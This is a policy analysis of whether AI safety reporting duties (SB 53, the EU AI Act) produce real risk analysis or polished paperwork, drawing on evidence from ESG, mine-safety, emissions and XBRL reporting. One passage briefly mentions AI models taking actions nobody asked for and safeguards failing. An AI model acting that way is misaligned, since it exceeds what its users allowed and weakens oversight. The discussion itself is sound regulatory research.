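The numbers in this example are illustrative. A form needs 60 points to pass. An hour of analysis earns 1 point and an hour of polishing earns 3, and each hour costs €100. The company can pass with 60 hours of analysis for €6,000 or 20 hours of polishing for €2,000. If the authority discovers that a polished file has no analysis behind it, the company loses €40,000 in fines and other costs.

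A company that cares only about money compares the €4,000 it saves by polishing with the expected cost of being caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that a firm complies only if compliance costs less than the chance of detection times the total loss. Here, polishing is cheaper if the chance of detection is below €4,000 / €40,000, or 10%.

If software cuts the cost of polishing from €2,000 to €100, the saving rises to €5,900 and the break-even chance of being caught rises to 14.75%. Suppose the authority catches 12% of empty files. Before the software, polishing had an expected cost of €6,800 (€2,000 for the work and €4,800 for the risk of being caught), so the company chose analysis, which costs €6,000. With the software, the expected cost of polishing falls to €4,900 and the company switches to it, even though the law and the authority have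 not changed.

How hard the 10% threshold is to reach depends on what share of files the authority opens and how often it recognises an empty one. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, which gives a 32% chance of catching any given fault in one audit and about 69% over three. The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for a polished file, which is meant to fool the reader. An authority that opens 40% of files needs to recognise an empty one 25% of the time to reach the 10% threshold, and 37% of the time once polishing costs €100. An authority that opens only 2% of files can't reach either threshold, even if it recognises every empty file it opens. For that detection rate to be enough, the loss from being caught would have to exceed €200,000 before the software arrived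 and €295,000 afterwards.

In the example so far, the form fails to prompt analysis but doesn't displace any, because a company that cares only about the fine would have done no analysis without the form either. A safety team that has 40 hours and can't hire, however, might spend all 40 on analysis if there were no form. With the form, 40 hours of analysis would earn only 40 points, so the team moves 10 hours to polishing. The remaining 30 hours of analysis earn 30 points and the polishing earns another 30, for a total of 60, but the form has displaced 10 hours of analysis.

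Faster polishing helps this team. If software can produce 60 points in an hour, the team makes up its shortfall in about 20 minutes and keeps more than 39 hours for analysis. But the same software makes an empty file more attractive to a company that never wanted to do the analysis.

Work on compliance fields displaces risk analysis only if the two draw on the same hours. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI vendor that doesn't face this tradeoff. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm, and spending on one doesn't make the other more expensive. It makes the system just auditable enough to sell, and does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. In their numerical example, where the customer can hardly switch vendors and there are no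 independent audits, the vendor cuts the probability of harm from 60% to 37%, although eliminating it would be worth the cost.

In this model, raising the minimum requirement always reduces harm until none is left, because a more auditable vendor is easier to catch and therefore prevents more harm. Documentation in the model never takes anyone away from safety work. That may be realistic for a large developer with a separate compliance department, but it is unrealistic for a start-up where two engineers do everything.

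### When a field needs the analysis

In the worked example, polishing could replace analysis completely, but some form fields can't be filled in honestly without analysis. To report how often the older candidate ranked lower, a developer has to run the pairs or make the number up, and a rerun could expose that lie. Suppose each point now takes an hour of analysis and 20 minutes of writing up the result, and neither earns anything without the other. The table compares the two cases for a company that does the minimum to pass and doesn't expect an inspection.

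| | Polishing can replace analysis | Each point needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Form needs 60 points | No analysis, 20 hours of polishing: €2,000 | 60 hours of analysis, 20 of writing: €8,000 |
| Form needs 90 points | No analysis, 30 hours of polishing: €3,000 | 90 hours of analysis, 30 of writing: €12,000 |
| Form needs 60 points and software does all the writing for €100 | No analysis: €100 | 60 hours of analysis: €6,100 |

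When polishing can replace analysis, a stricter form produces only more polishing. When each point needs both, the stricter form adds 30 hours of analysis, and writing software makes compliance easier without reducing the amount of analysis. But the 60-point form is four times as burdensome for the company, so it has more reason to lobby against the form or invent results.

Medical bonus schemes have produced both patterns. *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care* describes a study where bonuses led clinics to record smoking status for more patients but not to give more advice on quitting, since staff could fill in the record without discussing it. By contrast, *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* reports that bonuses also improved an unrewarded outcome where doctors treated it much like the rewarded ones, but not where the treatment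 differed.

Both effects can occur in the same organisation. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) studied a scheme that paid hospitals in north-west England for good care of certain conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia. Mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points, relative to other regions, among emergency patients who had other conditions and whose doctors had no contact with the scheme. But for every additional targeted patient a doctor treated per quarter, mortality among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008 points. Britteon and colleagues think hospitals moved resources away from patients with other conditions, while doctors applied what they learned from the scheme more widely. The overall increase in deaths was small and statistically insignificant.

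A safety form could work similarly. Engineers who run a required test may learn something that improves their other tests, while a team whose risk isn't on the form may lose staff. Measuring only the company's total effort could hide both effects.

### How far the assumptions hold

The company in the worked example gains only a pass from analysis. Real developers may also want to avoid lawsuits, keep customers or make their products safe. Suppose analysis would prevent a 2% chance of a €200,000 lawsuit. That benefit is worth €4,000, which makes analysis as cheap as ordinary polishing even if the authority never opens a file. Once polishing costs €100, the same benefit lowers the break-even chance of detection from 14.75% to 4.75%. Burnat and Davidson likewise find that liability for actual harm encourages prevention even when regulators have little evidence. They call this a stylised benchmark,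 and a real claimant still has to prove what caused the harm.

Reputation is less dependable, because it can also reward a well-completed form. Lu found that demand for nursing homes became sensitive to changes in the published scores. If customers judge AI developers by their published risk tables, concern for reputation will improve the tables, but it will improve the analysis only if outsiders have another way to learn what the tables leave out.

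The models also tend to treat a company as a single decision-maker, but the people who want to do the analysis may not control the budget, and a blank field gives them an argument for more resources. The hospital scheme that Britteon and colleagues studied was meant to reward good teams with extra investment, but hospitals often invested where scores were poor. If the 40-hour safety team used the form to obtain another 20 hours, it could earn all 60 points through analysis. The form would then have added 20 hours of analysis instead of displacing 10. The outcome depends largely on whether managers take the form seriously. According to *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, 80% of the nursing home administrators who answered a 2004 survey had looked at their first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid.

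Cheaper software may also reduce the cost of real analysis, for example by generating and running test cases. If analysis fell from €6,000 to €3,000 while polishing fell to €100, polishing would save €2,900 and the break-even chance would be 7.25%. That is lower than the original 10%, even though analysis would now cost 30 times as much as polishing instead of three times, because the company's choice depends on the difference in euros. Software can also help the authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that automated checks raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost. This is plausible for missing files and contradictory numbers, but a check that only confirms that every field has an answer would pass a polished file with no real analysis in it.

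A different kind of model avoids the problem by assuming that regulators can observe safety directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a minimum safety standard never reduces firms' investment in safety, although one that is too strict can drive a provider out of the market. This result assumes perfect enforcement, which a regulator that relies mostly on forms doesn't have.

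### Predictions to check

The models differ on how large these effects are, and some of their assumptions conflict, but they suggest several things to look for in the records of companies that have to report.

- **Risks without a field.** If forms displace analysis, testing should decline for risks that the form doesn't mention, especially at developers that can't add staff. If those risks get as much attention as similar developers give them without a form, displacement is unlikely.
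- **Test results and prose.** Fields that require a test result should lead to new tests. Text boxes that a company can fill without testing should produce longer and smoother answers, with no matching increase in dated test records.
- **Cheaper drafting.** Companies that face little liability and few inspections should produce better-looking files without doing more tests. Companies whose safety staff were short of time should do more tests, because they spend fewer hours on paperwork.
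- **Timing.** Work done for the reader should peak before a deadline or inspection and then fall. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nearly all of nursing homes' responses to an inspection disappeared as soon as it was over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better than others, so even a heavily polished form might rank developers correctly while making all of them look too safe.
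- **Outside access.** Burnat and Davidson predict that when regulators or independent evaluators can test systems themselves, the gap between reported and measured performance will narrow and vendors will spend more on preventing harm. If the gap narrows but spending doesn't rise, vendors have probably only become more accurate in what they report.

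## What ESG reporting did to company behaviour

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on companies that report injuries and emissions. They can see whether mines became safer or power plants cleaner after a reporting rule took effect, and whether anything got worse in areas the rule didn't cover. This evidence doesn't show how many hours a company spent thinking about a risk, with or without a form.

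Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much companies covered by a rule changed after it took effect, then subtracts the change at similar companies that the rule doesn't cover. If injuries fell by 20% at covered mines and by 8% at other mines, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of about 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better equipment, but not of other events that affected only the covered companies at the same time, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group.

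### Mine safety records in financial reports

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded. Inspectors had cited the mine more than 600 times for breaking safety rules over the preceding year and a half. According to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, a senator from the state responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress was drafting.

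The rule applies to mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They must include their safety records in their financial reports, and the required items look much like compliance fields. Mondaq (2012) lists several that owners report for each mine, including citations for "significant and substantial" violations and orders over an operator's unwarrantable failure to comply. Owners must also make a separate filing whenever inspectors issue an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

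All of this was already public on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate. Because the rule changed only where the information appeared, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could isolate the effect of showing it to investors. The study compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. The draft that the law scholar Karen Woody discusses in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* covered 151 registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at mines with registered owners relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%.

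*Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where several of the researchers worked, reports that the safety improvement came with a 0.9% drop in productivity relative to mines outside the rule. This drop makes the improvement more believable, because a company that only relabelled its injuries would have had no reason to produce less per worker.

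Mine operators report injuries to MSHA, while inspectors write the citations. An operator who wanted a better record could leave out some injuries, as Campbell's police officers left out complaints, but would find it harder to get an inspector to write fewer citations. Since injuries and citations fell by similar amounts, under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

It is less clear why managers responded to information that was already public. Christensen and his co-authors point to investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the MSHA website, according to Chicago Booth. The median fall in the share price after a citation was also 1.4 percentage points larger. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found no market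 reaction to safety incidents disclosed in periodic reports. These findings could both be right, because a filing about one alarming order is easier to notice than a table in a quarterly report. If so, the routine tables may have influenced managers through something other than the share price, or most of the effect may have come from the urgent filings.

Woody objects that a securities law is the wrong tool for mine safety because it covers only mine owners registered with the SEC, so it imposes costs on some companies and exempts others. Researchers used the exempt owners' mines as their comparison group, but the miners who worked there got no benefit from the rule.

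### Carbon emissions, reported and unreported

In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, and the ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. The rule set no limit on emissions. Much of the data was already public here too, because factories in the EU's emissions trading system sent verified figures to a central register. But a reader who wanted a company's total had to find out which factories it owned and add up their figures.

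*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 UK firms, mostly manufacturers, with about a hundred listed firms in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. The UK firms cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of production cost also fell, by about 13%, so they weren't simply making less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

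The emissions figures came from a register that used outside verifiers and the same methods before and after the rule, so a company could not have produced the 8% by writing a more flattering annual report. The mandate had an effect even though more than two-thirds of the UK firms had already been giving emissions data voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, an international reporting scheme. The leading AI developers were also publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 obliged them to, and the British result suggests that a mandate can still have an effect in such cases.

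The register covers only direct emissions from sites in Europe. A firm that shut down its own generator and bought electricity instead would look cleaner in this data, as would one that moved production to Asia. Downar and colleagues say they can't rule out a shift to sites outside Europe, though they cite other research that found no such substitution between countries. All the firms under the mandate were British, so anything else that happened to British industry in those years could affect the estimate, such as the reporting on diversity and human rights that the same regulations introduced. Downar and colleagues left out power producers because the UK had imposed an extra carbon charge on them in the same year. Twenty-four firms is a small group from which to estimate an 8% change.

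The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program lets researchers see what happened at facilities just outside a reporting rule. Since 2010 it has covered about 8,000 facilities that each emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year. They report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures online. The programme doesn't require anyone to cut emissions.

Power plants are a good test because even the small plants below the threshold were already sending emissions data to the federal government. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) used this data for 2,055 plants between 2004 and 2018. It measured emission rates, the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity, and then looked at the companies that owned the plants.

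| Comparison | Change in emission rate |
|---|---|
| Reporting plants, relative to non-reporting plants | Down 7.1% |
| The same, for plants owned by listed companies | Down 9.9% |
| The same, for plants with other owners | Down 6.0% |
| Companies with a reporting plant, relative to companies with none | No significant change |
| Non-reporting plants of companies that also had a reporting plant, relative to plants of companies with none | Up 25–56% |

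The first three rows resemble the British result. Part of the change was physical, since reporting plants that burned coal or oil were more likely than others to switch to a different main fuel. Natural gas became cheap in the same period, but it did so for the small plants too.

The last two rows suggest that companies cleaned up where the public was looking and became less careful elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. This is the closest finding in this literature to the prediction that effort will move away from risks that have no field on the form. Yang, Muller and Liang write in the abstract of the later journal version that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

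The evidence for leakage is weaker than the evidence for the 7% fall. The 25% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the 56% estimate doesn't adjust for lasting differences between companies. Both estimates come from a model in logarithms, and an exact conversion would give 28% and 74%. Companies with at least one reporting plant supplied 93% of the 744 yearly observations, so the company-wide comparison depends on about 50 observations of companies with no reporting plants.

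Leakage of this kind could hardly have cancelled the programme's effect in tons. If a reporting plant emits 1 million tons a year and cuts its emissions rate by 7% without changing its output, it emits 70,000 tons less. If its owner also has a small plant that emits 16,000 tons, a 56% increase there adds about 9,000 tons and brings that plant to the reporting threshold. The owner would need about eight such plants to offset the reduction, and the average company in the sample had between one and two plants that didn't report. The failure to find a company-wide fall may therefore be due more to the thin comparison group than to leakage.

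Leakage can also distort the first row of the table, because the rule made some of the supposedly unaffected comparison plants dirtier. When Yang and colleagues removed non-reporting plants whose owners also had reporting plants, the estimated reduction fell only slightly, to 6.4%.

Other work on leakage reaches conflicting conclusions. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical paper, concludes that disclosure mandates cause leakage even when companies must report emissions from their supply chains. In *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, a cross-country study, Tan, Luo and Su found that supply-chain emissions fell along with direct emissions after mandates took effect, which they interpret as a sign of real improvement. They also found that the effect of a mandate varied with a country's institutions, so a single figure such as 7% or 8% may not apply in other countries.

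AI safety forms also have thresholds, including SB 53's cut-offs for computing and revenue. A developer could respond as the power companies did, by giving more care to the models it has to describe and less to those just below the threshold. Because companies can respond this way, Yang and colleagues favour reporting without thresholds. That would be expensive for small AI companies, and it would not help with risks that the forms have no field for.

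### Reports that adapt to their readers

The mining and carbon studies measured company conduct, while two other groups of researchers studied the reports themselves after software began to read them. Their evidence concerns financial reports rather than ESG or safety reports, but it is the best available on what happens when a regulator turns a document into machine-readable fields.

In 2009 the SEC began to require companies to file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A company attaches a standard label to each figure so that software can find a particular one, such as its unpaid customer bills for 2010. The SEC started with companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $5 billion, added those above $700 million in 2010 and included the rest in 2011, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness*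 (2016). Because the start was staggered, researchers could compare companies with and without labels in the same year.

Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, counted the figures in the footnotes to companies' accounts, which explain items such as debts, interest rates and tax. When companies had to label each of these figures in XBRL, they began to report more of them than matched companies that didn't have to, even though XBRL did not require them to disclose anything new.

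Her explanation is that footnotes are useful but tedious, so a company gains little from including details that nobody will process and risks little by leaving them out. Once software can compare the same footnote across fifty competitors, a missing figure stands out, and investors or the SEC may ask about it. In an earlier draft, *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, Blankespoor (2012) found that the increase was larger at companies that were harder to understand, such as those in several industries, and smaller where investors were already sophisticated. This fits her explanation, because labels help most when footnotes are hard for investors to process.

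This is a good result for structured reporting. Companies expected their readers to pay more attention and gave them more to read, although they had no new duty to do so. An AI authority that could compare every provider's test results might get a similar response, as long as providers believed that someone would compare them.

*Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* found that the human-readable annual reports of the first companies to use XBRL became harder to understand. The effect was concentrated among companies that were smaller, had more figures to label or had more complicated finances, and it lasted at least into the following year. The paper tested whether the companies had simply disclosed more and concluded that this was probably not the reason. More likely, managers had less attention left for the prose.

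This comes close to measuring displacement. The results match what the incentive models predict when two tasks draw on the same hours, including a larger effect at small companies, which have fewer people to spare. But the decline was in writing rather than analysis, and a finance department that writes a worse paragraph about its debts may understand them as well as before. The researchers also inferred the shift in attention from documents and did not observe how managers spent their time. And the study covers companies that were new to the system, so some of the decline may have occurred because they were still learning it.

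*Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts' information environment?* found that after companies began labelling footnotes in detail, analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate, analysts disagreed less, and more of them followed each company. The benefits grew as analysts got used to the system. They were smaller at companies that created their own labels instead of using the standard ones, and the paper suggests that regulators may need to limit custom labels.

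That advice would be risky for a safety form. A company's own accounting label serves the same purpose as the "other" option on a form. Accountants have had centuries to agree on what belongs in a set of accounts, so an unusual label is quite likely to be unnecessary. But there is no settled list of the ways an AI model can cause harm, so an unusual entry on a safety form may be the most useful one.

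Companies also change their wording when they know that software is reading. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used download records to estimate what share of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that software would score as negative.

The timing makes the case persuasive. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors built it into their software. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on words from the new list relative to words found only on an older list of negative words in general English. A general wish to sound cheerful would have reduced the use of words from both lists.

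The study shows that these companies found out how their readers scored them and changed their wording to improve the score, which is window dressing in the economists' sense. It doesn't show that they hid bad news, because a filing with fewer negative words can still be accurate. Authorities that use language models to screen long safety files should expect developers to do the same. A developer could run its draft through a similar model and edit the text until no warnings appear, without anyone reassessing the risk.

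### Ratings that disagree

Emissions and injuries are among the easier things to measure in ESG reporting. Much of the rest consists of policies, procedures and a company's own judgement of how well it manages them, much like an AI safety file. Investors mostly don't read this material themselves, and instead buy ratings from firms that do.

If ESG ratings measured something well defined, raters would largely agree. *Aggregate Confusion*, a 2022 paper by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six leading ESG raters and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, with an average of 0.54. (A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 0.99.

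Berg and his colleagues then sorted hundreds of the raters' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Two raters can differ in scope, as when one includes lobbying and the other ignores it. They can give the same categories different weights. They can also measure the same category differently. For example, one may judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits workers bring. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

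Raters disagreed mostly because they chose different indicators. The invented recruitment company had the same difficulty when deciding what to count. A standard form would set the scope and could also set the indicator. Raters would then agree more, but this could be because they all had to rely on staff turnover when lawsuits were the better indicator.

The study also found a "rater effect", in which a rating firm that gave a company high marks in one category tended to give it high marks in others, possibly because analysts form an overall impression that influences how they judge the details. An assessor reading a well-presented safety file could easily do the same, and give weak sections higher marks because other sections are strong.

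Samuel Drempetic, Christian Klein and Bernhard Zwergel examined one widely used set of ESG scores in 2020 and found that companies tended to score better if they were larger, had more resources for providing data or had more data available. Raters may have mistaken disclosure for performance, or well-run companies may have performed better and also had more to report. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

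Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that the more a company disclosed, the more ESG raters disagreed about it. The result held when they used mandatory disclosure rules as a test, so it is unlikely to be explained by controversial companies choosing to disclose more. Raters also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. This is understandable, since raters can see whether a company has a workplace safety policy but can differ over how to judge a given number of injuries for a company of its size and industry.

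Form designers who want consistent assessments will be tempted to ask mainly about policies, because the answers are easy to compare and two assessors will usually give them the same mark. But these are also the answers a company can most easily improve without changing what it does.

### Europe's thousand datapoints

The EU tried to solve the inconsistency with detailed common rules. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 made large companies report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The first companies' reports, covering the 2024 financial year, were published in 2025. The original standards contain more than 1,000 datapoints, each a figure, a yes/no answer or a defined piece of text.

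No company has to report everything the standards ask for. It first works out which topics are material, either because the company has a significant effect on people or the environment or because the topic affects its finances. It can then leave out most of what the standards ask about the other topics. This is sensible, since a software company has little to report about its effect on fish stocks. It also requires the company to do some real analysis before it fills in the form.

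EFRAG, the advisory body that drafts the standards, reviewed 656 of the first reports in 2025. Nearly all the companies treated climate change and their own workforce as material, but they differed much more on topics such as pollution and biodiversity. Few companies reported on every topic. They would have differed less if they had filled in everything to be safe, so the materiality step seems to have had some effect. The reports can't show whether a company thought hard about biodiversity before leaving it out or just copied its competitors.

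Many companies complained that the exercise had turned into box-ticking. They objected partly to the materiality step itself. Auditors had to check it, so companies documented their reasons at length, even for topics that obviously didn't apply to them. The step was meant to save work but became one of the most laborious parts of the process. These complaints came from people who bore the cost and were lobbying to reduce it, and they are better evidence that the process took a lot of time than that it displaced analysis.

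The Commission proposed large cuts in February 2025. In February 2026, the EU adopted an amending directive that limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. Most companies the 2022 directive would have covered no longer have to report. For those that remain, EFRAG advised the Commission in December 2025 to cut the mandatory datapoints by 61% and drop all the voluntary ones. The Commission makes the final changes to the standards in a separate legal act based on that advice.

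The cuts may help readers as well as companies. Blankespoor describes a 1976 experiment in which people chose an apartment from lists of features such as rent and noise. They looked at all the information when there were few apartments and features, but only part of it as the lists grew. People might read a larger share of a shorter report, and a company has more reason to think about an answer it expects people to read.

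But cutting fields can also remove useful information. The European Central Bank warned in 2025 that the reduced scope would leave gaps in the data that banks and supervisors use to judge climate-related financial risks. To assess how exposed a bank's borrowers are to flooding, a supervisor needs figures from many companies, including those that don't interest activists or journalists. Judging by the American power plants, some companies that no longer report may also let their performance slip.

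When reporting requirements are simplified, what gets cut matters more than how much. The Commission planned, when it announced the overhaul, to give priority to numbers over narrative text because numbers are easier to compare and check. Much of the narrative in sustainability reports is boilerplate that can be cut without loss. In a safety file, the narrative may be where a developer admits that its test was too short, or that two teams disagreed about the result. Simplifying safety files by the Commission's rule would keep "57.5%" and delete the explanation of what the company did about it.

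The cuts would only reduce displacement if companies spent the time they saved on sustainability itself. They might equally well reduce the staff, especially those hired because of the reporting duty. The EU's new size limits offer a good opportunity to find out, because they split companies that had been preparing for the same duty into some that must report and others that needn't. Researchers could follow both groups and compare what they do about emissions and injuries, at least where someone outside the company records them.

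### From injuries to AI risk

Downar and colleagues cite a survey of the field which holds that a reporting rule changes conduct when its standard is precise and enforced, it makes something more visible, the information matters to people with a stake in the company, and managers are able and motivated to improve. AI safety reporting meets some of these conditions. SB 53 carries penalties and makes risk summaries public, and a developer's managers can pay for better safeguards. It is uncertain whether investors and customers care enough to punish a developer for a worrying summary.

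Precision is the hardest condition to meet. Two developers may both rate the risk of misuse as "low" but have different harms, users and safeguards in mind, so their ratings may not be comparable. In this respect, a catastrophic risk summary is more like an ESG rating than an emissions figure, where a ton of carbon dioxide means the same thing at every factory.

A rule's effect is also harder to detect when the outcome is rare, as mining shows. MSHA recorded 28 deaths among about 327,000 American miners in 2025. The injury rate was 175 times the death rate, which implies about 4,900 injuries. A rule that cut injuries by 13% would prevent more than 600 a year, far more than chance variation would explain. The same percentage cut in deaths would prevent three or four, and annual deaths ranged from 23 to 41 between 2019 and 2025 for many reasons. Even with thousands of mines and an outcome as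 unambiguous as death, nobody could have detected such an effect on deaths within a year or two.

AI catastrophes are much rarer than deaths in mines. Even if a reporting law halved the chance of a catastrophe from, say, 0.2% to 0.1% for each new frontier model, the chance of seeing none over 50 releases would rise only from about 90% to about 95%. Because the most likely outcome is no catastrophe with or without the law, a clean record wouldn't show whether the law worked. It wouldn't show that the risk was low either, since after 50 releases without a catastrophe, the true chance per release could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

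Less serious harms, such as safeguards that fail or models that take actions nobody asked for, happen often enough to count. They might serve as AI's equivalent of workplace injuries. In mining, the frequent failures and the rare disaster could share a cause, and Upper Big Branch had collected its 600 citations before it exploded. But people looked up that number because the mine exploded, and other mines with poor records didn't explode. The link is even less certain for AI. A developer could become very good at preventing its current models' weekly failures but learn little about a failure that only a more capable model would produce.

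The mining and carbon studies also had data that was independent of the reports they were studying. Christensen and his co-authors had inspectors' citations, and Downar and colleagues had verified emissions. Yang and colleagues estimated plants' emissions a second way, from the fuel they burned, and still found a reduction at reporting plants, though a smaller one of about 4%. With only the companies' own risk descriptions, all three groups could have found that the reports improved, but not that the companies' behaviour did. Outsiders with access to an AI model can rerun some tests, but they can't rerun a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

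The XBRL findings carry over more easily, because they concern what companies wrote. Someone could repeat the readability study on system cards, the reports developers publish about their models' tests and safeguards, and see whether the free text gets worse as the number of required fields grows. The obstacle is sample size, since Downar and colleagues had only 24 firms under the mandate and far fewer companies train frontier models.

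## Preparing the AI Act file for a high-risk system

No company has yet had to complete the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028. The available evidence therefore comes from companies preparing for the procedure and researchers testing tools on invented systems. It can show where people expect trouble, but not what providers will do once an authority can demand their files.

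The regulation's transition rule also lets providers avoid the procedure for some systems. If a provider sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a file until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 would need no file until its first significant design change. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives the company a reason to describe each update as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030.

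### From classification to registration

The table divides the provider's procedure into steps. The last column lists what a provider can supply without learning anything new about the risks.

| Step | What depends on analysis | What the provider can simply enter |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the system | Whether it poses a significant risk to people | The exemption it relies on, if any |
| Manage the risks | Finding, estimating, testing and reducing them | Nothing |
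| Compile the technical documentation | Test results, known limits, reasons for the choice of metrics | Version numbers, hardware, a list of standards |
| Apply standards | Fitting general requirements to the product | The standard's number |
| Assess conformity | Checking the product and its file against the law | Nothing |
| Sign the declaration | Nothing new | Names, date, standards used, signature |
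| Register | Nothing new | Contact details, purpose, status, countries of sale |

Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment. The provider of a listed system can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can never be exempt, which rules out the ranking software. A tool that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard layout might be exempt. To decide, its provider should find out, for example, how often the tool drops foreign qualifications and whether recruiters notice.

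A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system. Under the earlier wording, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, the entry had to contain the condition the provider relied on and "a short summary of the grounds". The 2026 amendments deleted the summary and kept the condition, so the register will contain a category such as "narrow procedural task" but no reasons. The provider must still document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can request it. The change therefore saves the company very little work but removes the only explanation the public could have read. The justification given in the regulation is that exempt systems pose no significant risk, which is the claim the summary was supposed to support.

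Risk management under Article 9 accounts for most of the analysis, and some of it requires sensitive data. The recruitment company can test for age bias using dates of birth, but to test for ethnic bias it may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The AI Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company has to record why other data would not work, and to answer honestly it must have considered the alternatives.

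Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover the system's purpose and versions, how the provider built and tested it, human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management, later changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. An engineer could write much of this from existing design documents, but some parts are hard to complete honestly without analysis. The provider must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible, explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and state how accurate the system is for the groups on which customers will use it. A signed report on paired job applications gives an authority a result, a date and a person to question. The description of the risk management system is weaker evidence, since a company can describe a procedure that its staff rarely follow.

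Small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees, will be able to provide the same elements on a simplified form that the Commission has to design. Since most EU companies are small or medium-sized, this form could become the usual one. Outside assessors must accept it, so the fields the Commission chooses will largely determine how much of their analysis these providers have to show.

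The documentation normally stays with the provider, which must keep it for ten years and hand it over if an authority asks. Under the amended Act, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain it through the market surveillance authority, in a "machine-readable format". But Annex IV lists topics without setting a format for the answers, so these bodies may still receive mostly prose.

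Technical standards could make these topics more specific. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal), authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

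The available standard is EN 18286, which took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to organise its compliance work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that it isn't specific to any sector. A standard this general can require the recruitment company to have a testing procedure, but can't specify how many pairs of applications to test or how large a gap the company may accept.

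Later standards may settle more of these questions, and the committees that write them would then partly decide how much analysis is enough. Outsiders have had trouble following the committees' work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these standards.

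The recruitment company then carries out the conformity assessment alone, under a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. The last check could catch a procedure that exists only on paper, but the person doing it works for the company that wants to sell the product.

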